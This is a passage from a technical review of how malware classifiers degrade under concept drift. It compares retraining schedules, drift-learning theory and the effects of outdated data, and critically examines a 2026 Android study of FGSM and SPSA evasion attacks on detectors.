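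This explanation assumes that the published F1 is the average over both classes, which the study's definition of F1 doesn't specify. Another of the study's results supports the assumption. In the tests that ignored time, all four neural networks had an F1 of 0.47 on the images, with accuracy of 0.88 or 0.89. A classifier that called every app benign would get almost exactly those scores if F1 were averaged over both classes.

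For the balanced columns, Sabbah and colleagues evened out the classes in each year, as they had on KronoDroid. They created the synthetic apps with SMOTE, which interpolates between a real sample and its near neighbours.

The test years must have been balanced as well as the training years. Only 9% of the original 2023 images are malware, and on such data a model with an accuracy of 0.80 could have a two-class average F1 of at most 0.67, but the F1 in the table is 0.80. The balanced scores therefore measure performance on an artificial population in which half the apps are malware and some of them are synthetic. The 2023 text test is based on only 32 real malware samples, so small differences in that column mean very little.

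Adding two more years of data clearly helped with images. F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.80 on balanced grayscale images and a third as much, from 0.66 to 0.77, on the original images. With text, balanced F1 rose only from 0.44 to 0.51, and random guessing on balanced data would score about 0.50.

A team that retrains annually would use each model in the first year after its training data ends. First-year F1 for balanced grayscale images rose from 0.52 in 2021 to 0.62 in 2022 and 0.80 in 2023, while for text it fell from 0.62 to 0.53 to 0.51. The text detector got worse despite annual retraining, so more history could not make up for features that had stopped separating the classes.

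Sabbah and colleagues conclude that text features are more susceptible to drift, partly because accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.55. But the 0.96 comes from the original data and the 0.55 from the balanced data, so most of that fall is due to the change in class mix. The decline in F1 from one year's model to the next is better evidence. Sabbah and colleagues also describe colour images as more resistant to drift than text. Colour images scored higher than grayscale when the training data was old (0.62 against 0.47), but both scored 0.80 once the model had trained on data through 2022.

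The gain on images could come from newer data or from more data. The 2019–2020 training set has 216 malware images before balancing, while the 2019–2022 set has 465. Keeping the training set the same size as the window expands would separate the two effects, but these experiments don't include that control.

### Periodic retraining without the history

Researchers use "periodic retraining" both for training on a growing history and for schedules that keep almost no past data. The August 2026 comparison by Berruz Chungata and colleagues uses the second kind of schedule.

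They took the five largest malware families in KronoDroid and trained models to tell one family from another, so the experiment had no benign apps. They sorted each family by date and cut it into batches of 50, with the first 30 samples for training and the last 20 for testing. The second family supplied a fixed set of 30 training and 20 test samples.

Their static model trains on the first batch and never changes. Their periodic schedule trains a new model for every batch, using that batch's 30 samples and the 30 fixed ones, then tests it on the remaining 20 of each. This is recent-window retraining with a very short window, since no samples of the drifting family carry over from earlier batches. It is also close to a same-year baseline, because each model is trained and tested on drifting-family apps from the same batch.

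The drift-triggered schedule was tested with three detectors. The best was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the samples in a batch. It reports drift if the ratio of samples outside the boundary to samples inside it changes by more than a set amount in a later batch. The second detector groups neighbouring batches into clusters and checks for a change in how well separated the clusters are. The third, maximum mean discrepancy, is a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution.

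The table below gives the average accuracy of a small neural network over 20 pairs of families. The last column is the approximate reduction in the number of models trained, compared with periodic retraining.

| Schedule | Accuracy | Fewer models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 82.5% | |
| Periodic | 96.7% | 0% |
| Triggered by one-class support vector machine | 94.9% | 65% |
| Triggered by clustering | 94.8% | 58% |
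| Triggered by maximum mean discrepancy | 93.8% | 69% |

New training data clearly helped, but the 14-point gap between the static and periodic schedules probably overstates the benefit. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tried up to 100 settings for each model and kept the one that scored best on the test samples. They acknowledge this and describe the result as an upper bound, arguing that all three schedules got the same treatment. But the static model was tuned to the test samples of only the first batch, while the periodic schedule had a model tuned to the test samples of every batch. Each batch had 40 test samples, so one lucky classification raises accuracy on that batch by 2.5 points.

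The fixed samples cause another problem because they are the 50 oldest from the second family. As the samples from the first family get newer, the model has to separate recent samples from very old ones. It can do this partly using their age, which Kan and colleagues' second rule is meant to prevent.

An earlier version of the experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) drew the second family's samples at random and chose model settings once per family. Periodic retraining still did much better than the static model. Retraining only when the clustering detector signaled drift came within 1% of periodic retraining on average and needed 256 models instead of 423. They again trained each periodic model on only one batch.

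Mishra and Stamp also found that the static model sometimes improved in later batches. They suggest that malware authors had reused old variants. If so, a model retrained without old samples may have to relearn those variants when they return. Keeping the full history may avoid this, but neither experiment measures that advantage.

The number of models trained is also an odd measure of effort here, because training on 60 samples takes very little time, whereas labelling can take analysts days. A drift detector could reduce labelling too, since a team that trains only on the latest batch needs labels only when the detector detects drift. The reduction would be smaller with an expanding window, because the team would still have to label the skipped batches before adding them to the pool.

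### What regular retraining leaves unrecovered

Even a model retrained last week has no examples of next week's malware. To estimate how much this lowers accuracy, Bošanský and colleagues compared a regularly retrained model with an idealised one whose training data also included samples from the future test period. They would expect a perfect forecast of new malware to improve accuracy by at most the difference between the two.

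They used two sets of Windows programs. The public one, EMBER2018, has a million files dated by month. They trained a neural network on three months and tested it on the fourth, then moved both periods forward by a month. The other set has 3.7 million files that the antivirus company Avast received in the second half of 2019, with about 10,000 clean and 10,000 malicious files per day. On this set, they trained on four weeks and tested on the fifth. Both schedules drop older data, so this too is recent-window retraining.

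A model that isn't retrained can fall behind within a few months. In the Avast data, models trained in July and early August detected only 60% to 75% of malware in some weeks of October, while models trained on September data detected over 95%. The decline was uneven, and the older models were back above 80% for a week in late November.

On EMBER2018, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the idealised model detected about 5 percentage points more malware than the retrained one in the first test months and over 12 points more in October. On the Avast data the gap was much smaller, even with a stricter target of 0.1%. Weekly retraining probably explains part of this, since malware has less time to change between rounds. But the Avast files also came from one continuous stream and were more evenly spread over time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to more frequent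 retraining.

Bošanský and colleagues repeated the test on the 21 families in each dataset whose features had shifted the most, using only 100 features. On these families, the idealised model detected 5.9 percentage points more malware on EMBER2018 and 7.0 points more on the Avast data. The gaps reached 15 and 24 points in the worst periods. A team that retrains every week can therefore have a good overall detection rate and still miss a lot of malware from a few fast-changing families.

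They also tried to close the gap by generating likely future samples. They trained neural networks to learn how each malware family had changed from one period to the next, applied the same changes to recent malware, and added the results to the training data. This raised detection by 1.3 points on EMBER2018 and 3.2 points on the Avast data, closing about 22% and 46% of the gap. Adding samples altered to fool the current model changed detection by −0.6 and +0.6 points, so those samples were poor forecasts of later malware.

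The idealised model's extra training files are a random part of the test period, so they can include close variants of the malware in the test. No real forecast could be that specific, so some of the gap is probably impossible to close without labels from the test period. The gap was also measured only for models trained on the last three months or four weeks. A longer history might have narrowed it by including old variants that returned, or widened it by adding patterns that no longer held.

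## Why cumulative training keeps outdated patterns

Expanding-window retraining gives an app from 2010 the same weight as one from last week. As the history grows, each new year makes up a smaller part of the training data, so the model can keep relying on a pattern that no longer holds for recent apps. Few experiments isolate this effect, so it is hard to tell how many of a real detector's errors it causes.

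### The pool as a mixture of years

Let $n_t$ be the number of labelled apps from year $t$, $P_t$ the joint distribution of features and labels in that year, and $N$ the total number of apps up to year $T$. A random app from the pool then follows the distribution

$$Q_T=\sum_{t\le T}\frac{n_t}{N}\,P_t$$

*Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) derives the same mixture for data that arrives continuously, with an integral in place of the sum. Training minimises the average error over $Q_T$, but the deployed model must classify apps from $P_{T+1}$. If every year contributes the same number of apps, the newest year has 10% of the weight in a ten-year dataset and 5% in a twenty-year dataset.

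This problem can be much worse when some years contribute far more apps than others. Using KronoDroid's real-device counts, a team retraining at the end of 2018 would get 10% of its malware but only 2.3% of its benign apps from that year. Apps from 2011 would make up 69% of the benign set, so the model would learn what a benign app looks like mainly from seven-year-old apps. A company with a steady supply of new apps would have training data spread more evenly across years.

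A classifier has to estimate the label given the features. In the pool, this is

$$Q_T(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_t n_t\,P_t(x)\,P_t(y\mid x)}{\sum_t n_t\,P_t(x)}$$

The weight of year $t$ is now $n_tP_t(x)$, which is proportional to the number of apps that had features $x$ that year. An old year can therefore dominate the estimate for one permission, even if every year has the same number of apps, because more apps requested that permission then.

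### A permission that changes meaning

Suppose the training pool contains 10,000 old apps that request a certain permission, 90% of which are malware, and 1,000 newer apps that request it, 20% of which are malware. Malware then makes up 9,200 of the 11,000 apps, or 83.6%. If the other features don't separate the old apps from the new ones, the model flags every app with the permission. It classifies only 20% of the newer apps correctly, while a model that labeled them all benign would classify 80% correctly.

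More data of the newer kind corrects this very slowly. With $m$ newer apps in the pool, the malware share drops below half when

$$\frac{9{,}000+0.2m}{10{,}000+m}<\frac12,\qquad\text{that is, when } m>13{,}333$$

At 1,000 new apps a year, this takes more than 13 years. A model trained only on recent apps would switch almost immediately, because a random sample of just ten recent apps would have a benign majority 97% of the time.

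These numbers are invented, and they describe a severe case because the more likely label changes from malware to benign. If 60% of the newer apps were malware, a model trained on the pool would overestimate the risk at 87.3%, but "malware" would still be the better guess. Most of the harm from outdated data occurs where the majority label has changed. Some can also occur elsewhere, because a team that sets its threshold by false-alarm rate needs the model to rank apps correctly, and a model trained on the pool would rank these apps too high.

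Collecting more old data can't solve the problem. Valavi and colleagues measure a dataset by its equivalent size, the amount of current data that would train an equally good model. They prove that even unlimited data from a distribution other than the current one has a finite equivalent size. In the permission example, an unlimited supply of old apps would only make the model's estimate of the 90% figure more precise.

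Their theorem is about estimating a whole probability distribution, which is harder than choosing between two labels. They also measured how quickly training data becomes less useful, using Reddit posts from 2006 to 2018 and a small version of the language model GPT-2. After about seven years, 100 MB of text was as useful for training as 50 MB of current text. They trained each model on posts from a single period, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding old text to new text makes a model worse. Malware samples may become outdated faster than ordinary writing, because attackers have a reason to change their malware.

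### Sample size and age

Discarding old apps leaves fewer to learn from, and a model trained on a small sample fits patterns that appear in it only by chance. A rough formula describes the tradeoff between using outdated data and having too little data.

Suppose every year supplies $n$ apps, and each year back in time is a further distance $d$ from the apps the model will classify. A team trains on the latest $w$ years and tests on the next one. The training years are at distances $d, 2d, \dots, wd$ from the test year, with an average of $d(w+1)/2$. Sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of apps, so write it as $c/\sqrt{wn}$, where $c$ is larger for more complex models. An illustrative bound on the error added by drift and limited data is then

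$$B(w)=\frac{d(w+1)}{2}+\frac{c}{\sqrt{wn}}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

$$\frac d2-\frac{c}{2\sqrt n}\,w^{-3/2}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w^*=\left(\frac{c}{d\sqrt n}\right)^{2/3}$$

With $c=1$ and $n=2{,}500$, the best window is about 1.6 years for $d=0.01$ and 7.4 years for $d=0.001$. The table gives the bound for several window lengths.

| Years in training set | Bound at $d=0.01$ | Bound at $d=0.001$ |
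|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.109 | 0.015 |

Under slow drift, keeping ten years of data is practically as good as keeping the ideal seven, but under fast drift it doubles the bound. In both cases, an expanding window eventually becomes too long because the drift term keeps growing while the sampling term shrinks by less and less.

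The best window also gets shorter as the number of apps per year grows. An eightfold increase halves $w^*$, so a large antivirus company should discard old data sooner than a small one facing the same drift. Valavi and colleagues use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, advising a growing firm to rely less on its accumulated data and more on new data.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

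- Every year has the same number of apps. If not, the average age of the training apps replaces $(w+1)/2$. For a KronoDroid model trained through 2018 and tested in 2019, the average age is 7.6 years for benign apps and 5.1 for malware, compared with 6 if the eleven years were equal in size.
- Drift moves in one direction at a constant rate, so an older year is always a worse match.
- The apps are independent. Malware isn't, since the 41,382 real-device samples in *KronoDroid* belong to only 240 families. Close variants add less information than unrelated samples, which makes the effective $n$ smaller and the best window longer.
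- The window that minimises the bound also comes close to minimising the actual error, which it may not.

### What drift-learning theory guarantees

Theorists have studied this trade-off since the early 1990s. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) considers samples that arrive one at a time, each from a slightly different distribution. It measures the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in error rate that any model in the chosen class would have between them. By this measure, $d=0.01$ in the yearly formula means that no model's error rate changes by more than one percentage point from one year to the next. Android malware seems to drift faster than that, judging by how quickly frozen models declined on the LAMDA benchmark.

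Let $r$ be the number of recent samples used for training, $\Delta$ the largest drift between consecutive samples, and $\nu$ the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the model class. This dimension is the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. Up to constant factors, the error beyond that of the best model in the class is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}}+r\Delta$$

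The best $r$ is of order $(\nu/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$, which gives an error of order $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$. Mazzetto and Upfal credit this result to earlier work, mainly from the 1990s. Substituting $r=wn$, $\Delta=d/n$ and $c=\sqrt\nu$ gives exactly the same $w^*$ as the yearly formula.

The best window also depends heavily on $c$. A linear classifier over KronoDroid's 166 permission columns has a VC dimension of 167, so $c$ would be about 13. With $n=2{,}500$ and $d=0.01$, this lengthens the best window from 1.6 years to 8.7. The theory also leaves out constant factors, so it is better for predicting how the best window changes than for choosing its length.

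Mazzetto and Upfal also prove a lower bound. For any learning method, some sequence of distributions within the allowed drift produces an excess error of this order with probability at least 1/8. A better algorithm therefore can't avoid the trade-off in the worst case, although real drift may be much milder.

Earlier methods required $\Delta$ in advance, but no malware team knows it. The 2023 algorithm starts with the latest sample and keeps doubling its window. Before each doubling from $r$ to $2r$ samples, it finds the largest difference, across all models in the class, between a model's error rate on the latest $r$ samples and its error rate on the latest $2r$. It doubles the window if this difference is small and stops if it is large. The resulting error bound is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. If there is no drift, the algorithm keeps more than half of the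 history.

Computing that largest difference exactly is too slow for many kinds of model, but an approximation with a known accuracy also works. The guarantee also requires independent samples. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) estimates the sampling error from the data instead of assuming the worst case. This can give a tighter bound, but the paper addresses a different problem, learning the probabilities of discrete outcomes.

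### When old data is harmless or useful

In virtual drift, $P_t(y\mid x)$ is the same in every year, so it factors out of the sum in the formula for $Q_T(y\mid x)$, and the pool gives the correct label probabilities however old its apps are. The only drawback of keeping the old apps is then the extra computing time, and they help wherever recent examples are scarce.

Old training data can cause errors even when the rules separating malware from benign apps stay the same, if the model is too simple to represent those rules. Suppose that in every year, apps that send no text messages are benign, apps that send a few are malware, and apps that send many are benign messaging apps. Old apps mostly send none or a few, while new apps mostly send a few or many. A model with a single cut-off on the number of messages can't represent all three rules. If most of its training data is old, it learns to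 flag every app that sends any messages and misclassifies the new messaging apps. A decision tree with two cut-offs classifies all three groups correctly, so including the old apps does it no harm.

Old data can be useful even when labels change, provided they change back. Mazzetto and Upfal construct an example in which two small groups of inputs alternate in having the opposite label from today's. Each step brings a drift of $\Delta$, but no past distribution is more than $\Delta$ from the current one. A method that assumes drift accumulates would use about $\Delta^{-2/3}$ samples and guarantee an error of about $\Delta^{1/3}$. For $\Delta=0.001$, ignoring constants, that means 100 samples and an error of 0.1. Using a long enough history brings the guarantee down to about 0.001. So a team deciding whether to keep its 2012 apps should compare them directly with current apps, because adding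 up the changes from year to year could make the old apps look far less relevant than they are.

Something like this happens on Android. In *Fast & Furious*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2022) tracked the most common terms in app manifests and found that the one for receiving text messages dropped out of the list and returned many times. They attribute this to Google restricting access to text messages and attackers looking for ways around the restrictions. Malware families common in McNdroid's 2013 data also became much rarer in 2017 and partly recovered by 2019. A team that deleted its old samples in 2018 would have lost many examples of these families just before they became more common again. Drift detectors are of limited help here because, as Berruz Chungata and colleagues point out, recurring drift is harder to detect than abrupt drift.

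### Nearest neighbours, linear models and trees

If the old and new apps in the permission example have identical features, no model can tell them apart. A model needs a feature that differs between them, such as a programming interface that only newer apps use. Models differ in how well they can use such a feature.

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an app by a vote among the most similar training apps. If old and new apps look identical, five neighbours drawn at random from the pool would have a malware majority 97% of the time. If new apps also differ from old ones in several other columns, their nearest neighbours will mostly be other new apps, and the vote will be correct however many old apps the pool contains. The old pattern therefore persists only where old apps are still the closest match. But the classifier uses every column to measure similarity, including columns unrelated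 to malware, so the closest match may be a poor one.

A linear model has one weight per feature, and that weight applies to apps of every age. Suppose a permission indicates malware in old apps but benign software in new ones. The model can't give the permission a different sign for each group, so the larger group largely determines the sign. If the weight is positive, the model can compensate with a negative weight on an interface that new apps use, but that lowers the malware score of every app that uses the interface, including new malware that doesn't request the permission.

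A decision tree can split on the new interface first and then treat the permission differently in each branch, so the old and new rules can coexist. The tree will make this split only if the pool has enough new apps to make it worthwhile. A random forest also considers only some of the features at each split, so some of its trees may not use the interface.

This reasoning suggests that trees should perform best when trained on a long history. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, random forests and gradient boosting were steadier over time than nearest neighbours and usually scored higher, especially with early training years. This is weak support for the mechanism, because trees are often better on tables of permissions and system calls even without drift, and the study includes no test of whether outdated neighbours caused the nearest-neighbour errors.

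### Outdated features

Pooling data from many years can also keep outdated features in use. Suppose a team uses only the most frequent terms in its apps as features. A new term that appears in 60% of the newest year's apps has a frequency of only 6% in a ten-year pool. A term that appeared in 10% of apps in each of the other nine years, but is no longer used, has a frequency of 9% and ranks higher. The team could therefore leave out the new term even if it rebuilt its feature list every month.

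Experiments have given conflicting results on how much an old feature list matters. In *Is It Overkill?* (2023), Chen, Zhang and colleagues selected 20,000 Drebin features from Android apps of early 2015, then retrained a neural network every month through 2021 on the latest three months of data. Keeping the 2015 features worked as well as selecting new ones each month, and slightly better in the later years. By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of the original features still appeared in any app in the window, but these were evidently enough. The result was similar for Windows programs. Updating the features mattered only when the detectors were trained on noisy labels.

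Ceschin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion and recommend rebuilding the features whenever drift occurs. On apps from AndroZoo, rebuilding raised F1 from 65.86% to 75.05% for a random forest, but by only 0.33 points for a linear classifier. With a different drift detector, rebuilding lowered the linear classifier's score from 72.41% to 67.05%. Rebuilding also meant training a new classifier from scratch, so the features may not be responsible for the whole difference.

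The size of the feature set may explain some of the disagreement. Ceschin and colleagues used 800 features, the 100 most frequent terms from each of eight text fields. A few dozen obsolete terms would hurt more among 800 features than among 20,000. Chen and colleagues also tried 10,000 and 50,000 features and saw no notable change, but they tried nothing close to 800. They always trained on recent apps, so their result shows that old features can work with new data, but it is little evidence of how old features work with old data.

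### Outdated labels

Labels go out of date when antivirus companies revise their verdicts. Suppose early verdicts miss 20% of malware. A group of apps that is 60% malware then appears to be 48% malware, and the model learns to classify those apps as benign. If the team never rechecks its labels, every later round of retraining repeats these errors, even after the correct verdicts become available.

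Rechecking takes less work than manual labelling, and it turns this problem into a reason to keep old data. Because verdicts take about a year to settle, a team that rechecks will have more reliable labels for its older apps than for its newest ones. The first version of *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) uses a dataset that ends in December 2016 so that the malware labels would have time to settle. There are therefore good measurements of the benefit of retraining with stable labels, but not of the harm from leaving early labels in the training pool.

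### Shifted class proportions

The pool can also have the wrong share of malware, even if the features within each class never change. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an app is malicious given its features are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common those features are in malware than in benign apps. A model trained on the pool takes its prior odds from the pool's share of malware.

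KronoDroid shows that class proportions can favour training on a long history. At the end of 2014, the real-device pool is 48% malware, so a model trained on the whole pool flags apps whose likelihood ratio is above about 1.1. The apps from 2015 are 66% malware, which calls for a cut-off of about 0.5. A model trained on 2014 alone, when 93% of the apps were malware, would use a cut-off of 0.08 and flag far too many apps. The full history matches 2015 better because the large supply of benign apps from 2011 happens to offset the shortage in later years, so the advantage has little to do with the age of the data.

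This is also the easiest mismatch to correct. If only the proportions have changed, the model still ranks apps correctly, so moving the decision threshold is enough. A new threshold wouldn't work for the changed permission, because the model ranks those apps in the wrong order.

### Measurements of cumulative retraining

Ceschin and colleagues provide the most striking evidence against keeping all past data. Their cumulative schedule retrained both the classifier and the feature list every month on all apps seen so far, then tested on the following month. They compared this with a model that learned from each app as it arrived. When the drift detector ADWIN found that recent data differed too much from older data, they dropped the older data and trained a new model on the rest. The table gives F1 for both schedules.

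| Dataset and model | All past data | Restart after drift |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin collection, random forest | 80% | 84.44% |
| Drebin collection, linear | 73.40% | 89.19% |
| AndroZoo, random forest | 11.4% | 75.05% |
| AndroZoo, linear | 9.16% | 74.31% |

On AndroZoo, the cumulative forest caught almost 70% of malware in January 2017 but less than 5% in March 2019. The gap of more than 60 points probably doesn't measure the harm done by old data, because the restarting model received each app's correct label immediately after classifying it, while the cumulative model could wait up to a month.

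The two schedules also seem to have been scored differently. The restarting model's F1 matches its published precision and recall. The cumulative forest's precision of 79.61% and recall of 8.25% would give an F1 of 15%, so the published 11.4% is probably an average of monthly scores. Such an average gives late months with few apps as much weight as busy months. The monthly results that Ceschin and colleagues describe also begin in 2017, although most of the apps date from 2016, when the restarting model was already being tested.

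In a second experiment, which is easier to interpret, Ceschin and colleagues cut each dataset into eleven equal parts in time order and repeated the comparison from ten starting points. Cumulative training again did worst on AndroZoo, but it did best on the Drebin collection with a random forest. Most of the Drebin apps date from 2011 and 2012, so they had little time to go out of date. These results fit the trade-off between sample size and age, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

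Keeping old data doesn't necessarily make performance collapse on AndroZoo apps, since monthly retraining on all past data worked well in Kan and colleagues' four-year test. Ceschin and colleagues may have got poor results because they chose their 800 features by frequency over the whole pool, which favours old terms, but they didn't test this separately.

In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) also retrained on the full history. They compared the retrained model with one they never updated, fixing the false-alarm rate at 1%.

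| Data and model | F1 without retraining | F1 with full history |
|---|---|---|
| Android, linear support vector machine | 80.0% | 85.4% |
| Android, random forest | 78.1% | 86.1% |
| Windows, random forest | 66.3% | 91.4% |

The reported gains from retraining on Android may be too low. Minnei and colleagues date the initial training apps from 2017 to 2021 and the test apps from January 2020 to June 2022. Unless one of these dates is a mistake, the model without retraining had already seen apps from part of the test period.

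They also warn that old samples can accumulate until they dominate the training set, and they suggest a sliding window for long deployments. They didn't test this, since they kept every sample in their own experiments. One of their results suggests that the share of new apps isn't decisive, because a small number of well-chosen new apps can correct a model trained mostly on old ones. When they added labels for a carefully chosen 10% of the new Android apps, the linear model scored 86.3%, slightly better than with all of them. With a random 10%, it scored only 81.6%.

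Minnei and colleagues did measure whether the patterns in the training set still held in the test data. For each feature $j$, they set $a_j$ to $+1$ if it was significantly associated with malware, $-1$ if with benign apps and 0 if neither. Comparing the training value $a_j^{tr}$ with the test value $a_j^{ts}$ over $d$ features (here $d$ is a count, not drift) gives a stability score:

$$\beta=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(a_j^{tr}a_j^{ts}-\mathbb{I}\left[|a_j^{tr}|+|a_j^{ts}|=1\right]\right)$$

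A feature adds 1 to the score if its association persists across the two sets, and subtracts 1 if the association reverses or is significant in only one of them. The score correlated with F1 at 0.58 on Android and 0.72 on Windows. Full-history retraining had the most stable associations of the schedules compared, so adding new apps updated the training data even though the old apps remained.

The stability score can miss the kind of change in the permission example. If 10% of all new apps are malware but 20% of new apps with the permission are, the permission is still associated with malware. It therefore counts as stable, even though its malware rate used to be 90%. The score also depends on sample size, because weak associations become significant in larger datasets.

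*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* offers outdated data as a possible explanation for why expanding-window retraining doesn't fully restore resistance to evasion. It suggests that old samples "may dilute adaptation to recent benign behavior" and to new malware families. This is plausible given how old KronoDroid's benign apps are, but the study never tests it directly, because its size-matched and recent-window controls change both the age of the data and the class balance. A direct test would find groups of apps with nearly the same features whose majority label changed between years, then check whether the retrained model's errors are concentrated in those groups. An even simpler test would be to remove most of the 2011 benign apps and retrain.

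## How far retraining restores resistance to evasion: the 2026 Android study

A retrained detector can classify ordinary apps well and still be easy to evade. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Birzeit University and the University of Central Florida, uses KronoDroid apps to measure both how well detectors classify ordinary apps and how well they resist evasion. It concludes that expanding-window retraining "mitigates, but does not eliminate, robustness loss". The results support this for models that use static features, although the share of the loss recovered on real-device data is 85% or 20% depending on the baseline. Among models that use system calls, the retrained ones did worse than the single-year ones on both ordinary and altered apps.

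The researchers tested seven classifiers: a random forest, gradient boosting, nearest neighbours and four neural networks. They trained each one in four settings, using either static or dynamic features from either the emulator or the real device.

### Altering apps to fool a surrogate

An attacker with access to a model's parameters can calculate which changes to an app would do most to mislead the model. The calculation only works if the model's output varies smoothly with its inputs, and a random forest's doesn't. The researchers therefore trained a simpler model, a logistic regression, on the same data as the classifiers. They altered the test apps to fool this surrogate, then gave the altered apps to the seven classifiers. This can work because models trained on the same data often make similar mistakes.

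Their main attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let $L(x,y)$ be the surrogate's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is for an app with features $x$ and label $y$. The method moves every feature by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

For a logistic regression with weights $w$, the gradient is $(p-y)\,w$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of malware. Malware has $y=1$, so $p-y$ is negative and the attack moves each feature in the direction opposite to its weight's sign, while for benign apps it does the reverse. The researchers changed only the features with the largest gradients, up to nine for static features. With a linear surrogate, those nine are the same for every app, so the attack applies one fixed list of changes to malware and the reverse changes to benign apps.

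Suppose the surrogate gives a weight of 2.0 to the permission to read the phone's state, 1.5 to the permission to send text messages and −1.0 to the permission to control vibration, with a constant of −2. A malware sample that requests only the first two permissions scores 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% probability of malware. Removing both permissions and adding vibration lowers the score to −3 and the probability to 5%. Whether these changes would also alter a random forest's classification depends on how much the forest relies on the same permissions.

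After each attack, the researchers rounded the features to valid values, a step they call projection. A static feature had to be 0 or 1, so the attack couldn't remove a permission that an app never requested. A system-call count had to be a whole number and could change by at most one, although malware typically makes thousands of calls in a minute. A real attacker could easily add hundreds, so these results are weak evidence of how well a system-call detector would resist a serious attempt.

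The second attack, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), estimates the gradient without calculating it. It adds a small random step to all the features at once, subtracts the same step, and compares the two outputs. If $v$ is a random list of +1s and −1s and $\delta$ is a small number, the estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{L(x+\delta v)-L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v$$

A single gradient estimate is noisy, so attackers average or repeat many of them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that each estimate takes two evaluations of the model, however many features there are. Changing one feature at a time would take 576 evaluations for 288 system calls. The method is useful when an attacker can query a model but can't see inside it. In this study, the researchers ran it on the surrogate, whose exact gradient they already had, so it could add little to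 FGSM.

The table gives the number of features each attack tried to change, the number still changed after projection, and the attack success rate (ASR) for single-year models.

| Setting | FGSM, tried | FGSM, left | FGSM ASR | SPSA, tried | SPSA, left | SPSA ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, static | 9.00 | 4.33 | 0.222 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Emulator, dynamic | 18.11 | 5.16 | 0.003 | 4.78 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
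| Real device, static | 9.00 | 4.86 | 0.182 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Real device, dynamic | 18.52 | 4.50 | 0.002 | 6.15 | 0.57 | 0.000 |

SPSA never succeeded because projection undid almost all of its changes. On static features, its steps were probably smaller than one half, so rounding returned every feature to its original value and the classifiers received unaltered apps. Even without this problem, a failed attack wouldn't prove that a model is safe. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), which used SPSA against image classifiers, points out that any attack gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. The researchers accept that SPSA's failure is uninformative and base their main analysis on FGSM.

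They also report the percentage of changes that projection removed, but these figures don't match the counts. For SPSA on real-device dynamic features, they give 43%, though the average number of changes fell by 91%. The 43% could be the share of apps that lost every change. If 43% lost them all and the rest kept one each, the average would be 0.57, as in the table.

### Measuring resistance

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x_i$ one of $n$ test apps, $x_i'$ its altered version and $y_i$ its correct label. Adversarial accuracy (AA) and ASR are

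$$\mathrm{AA}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb I[f(x_i')=y_i],\qquad \mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb I[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f(x_i')\ne y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb I[f(x_i)=y_i]}$$

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 apps correctly. The attack flips 12 of those decisions and accidentally corrects 3 of the 20 mistakes. The ASR is 12/80, or 15%, and the AA is 71%. Accidental corrections also happen in practice. *When Adversarial Perturbations Meet Concept Drift* (Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, 2024) tested 48 network-intrusion detectors over periods of eight days and four years. The alterations lowered detection of drifted attacks overall, but some made attacks easier to detect.

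Both measures cover malware and benign apps, so getting a benign app flagged as malware counts as a success, even though it doesn't help someone trying to hide malware.

Three more measures compare a later test year $u$ with the same-year baseline for a model whose training data end in year $t$. Written as formulas, with the small constant $\epsilon$ in its usual place, the researchers' verbal definitions are

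$$\mathrm{RobustDrop}=\mathrm{AA}_{t,t}-\mathrm{AA}_{t,u}$$

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}=\mathrm{ASR}_{t,u}-\mathrm{ASR}_{t,t},\qquad \mathrm{AAF}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{t,u}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{t,t}+\epsilon}$$

The last measure, the adversarial amplification factor (AAF), is above 1 if the attack succeeds more often in the later year than in the baseline year. It is unreliable when the baseline is near zero, since a rise in ASR from 0.1% to 0.4% would roughly quadruple it. RobustDrop can rise even if the attack works no better than before, because a model that makes more mistakes on unaltered apps also has a lower AA.

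### Resistance and the temporal gap

For single-year models under FGSM, RobustDrop tended to be larger when the gap between training and testing was longer. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if every increase in the gap brings a larger drop. The last column below leaves out the gap of zero.

| Setting | Correlation | p-value | Correlation without gap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
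| Emulator, static | 0.758 | 0.003 | 0.69 |
| Emulator, dynamic | 0.681 | 0.010 | 0.59 |
| Real device, static | 0.692 | 0.009 | 0.61 |
| Real device, dynamic | 0.560 | 0.046 | 0.44 |

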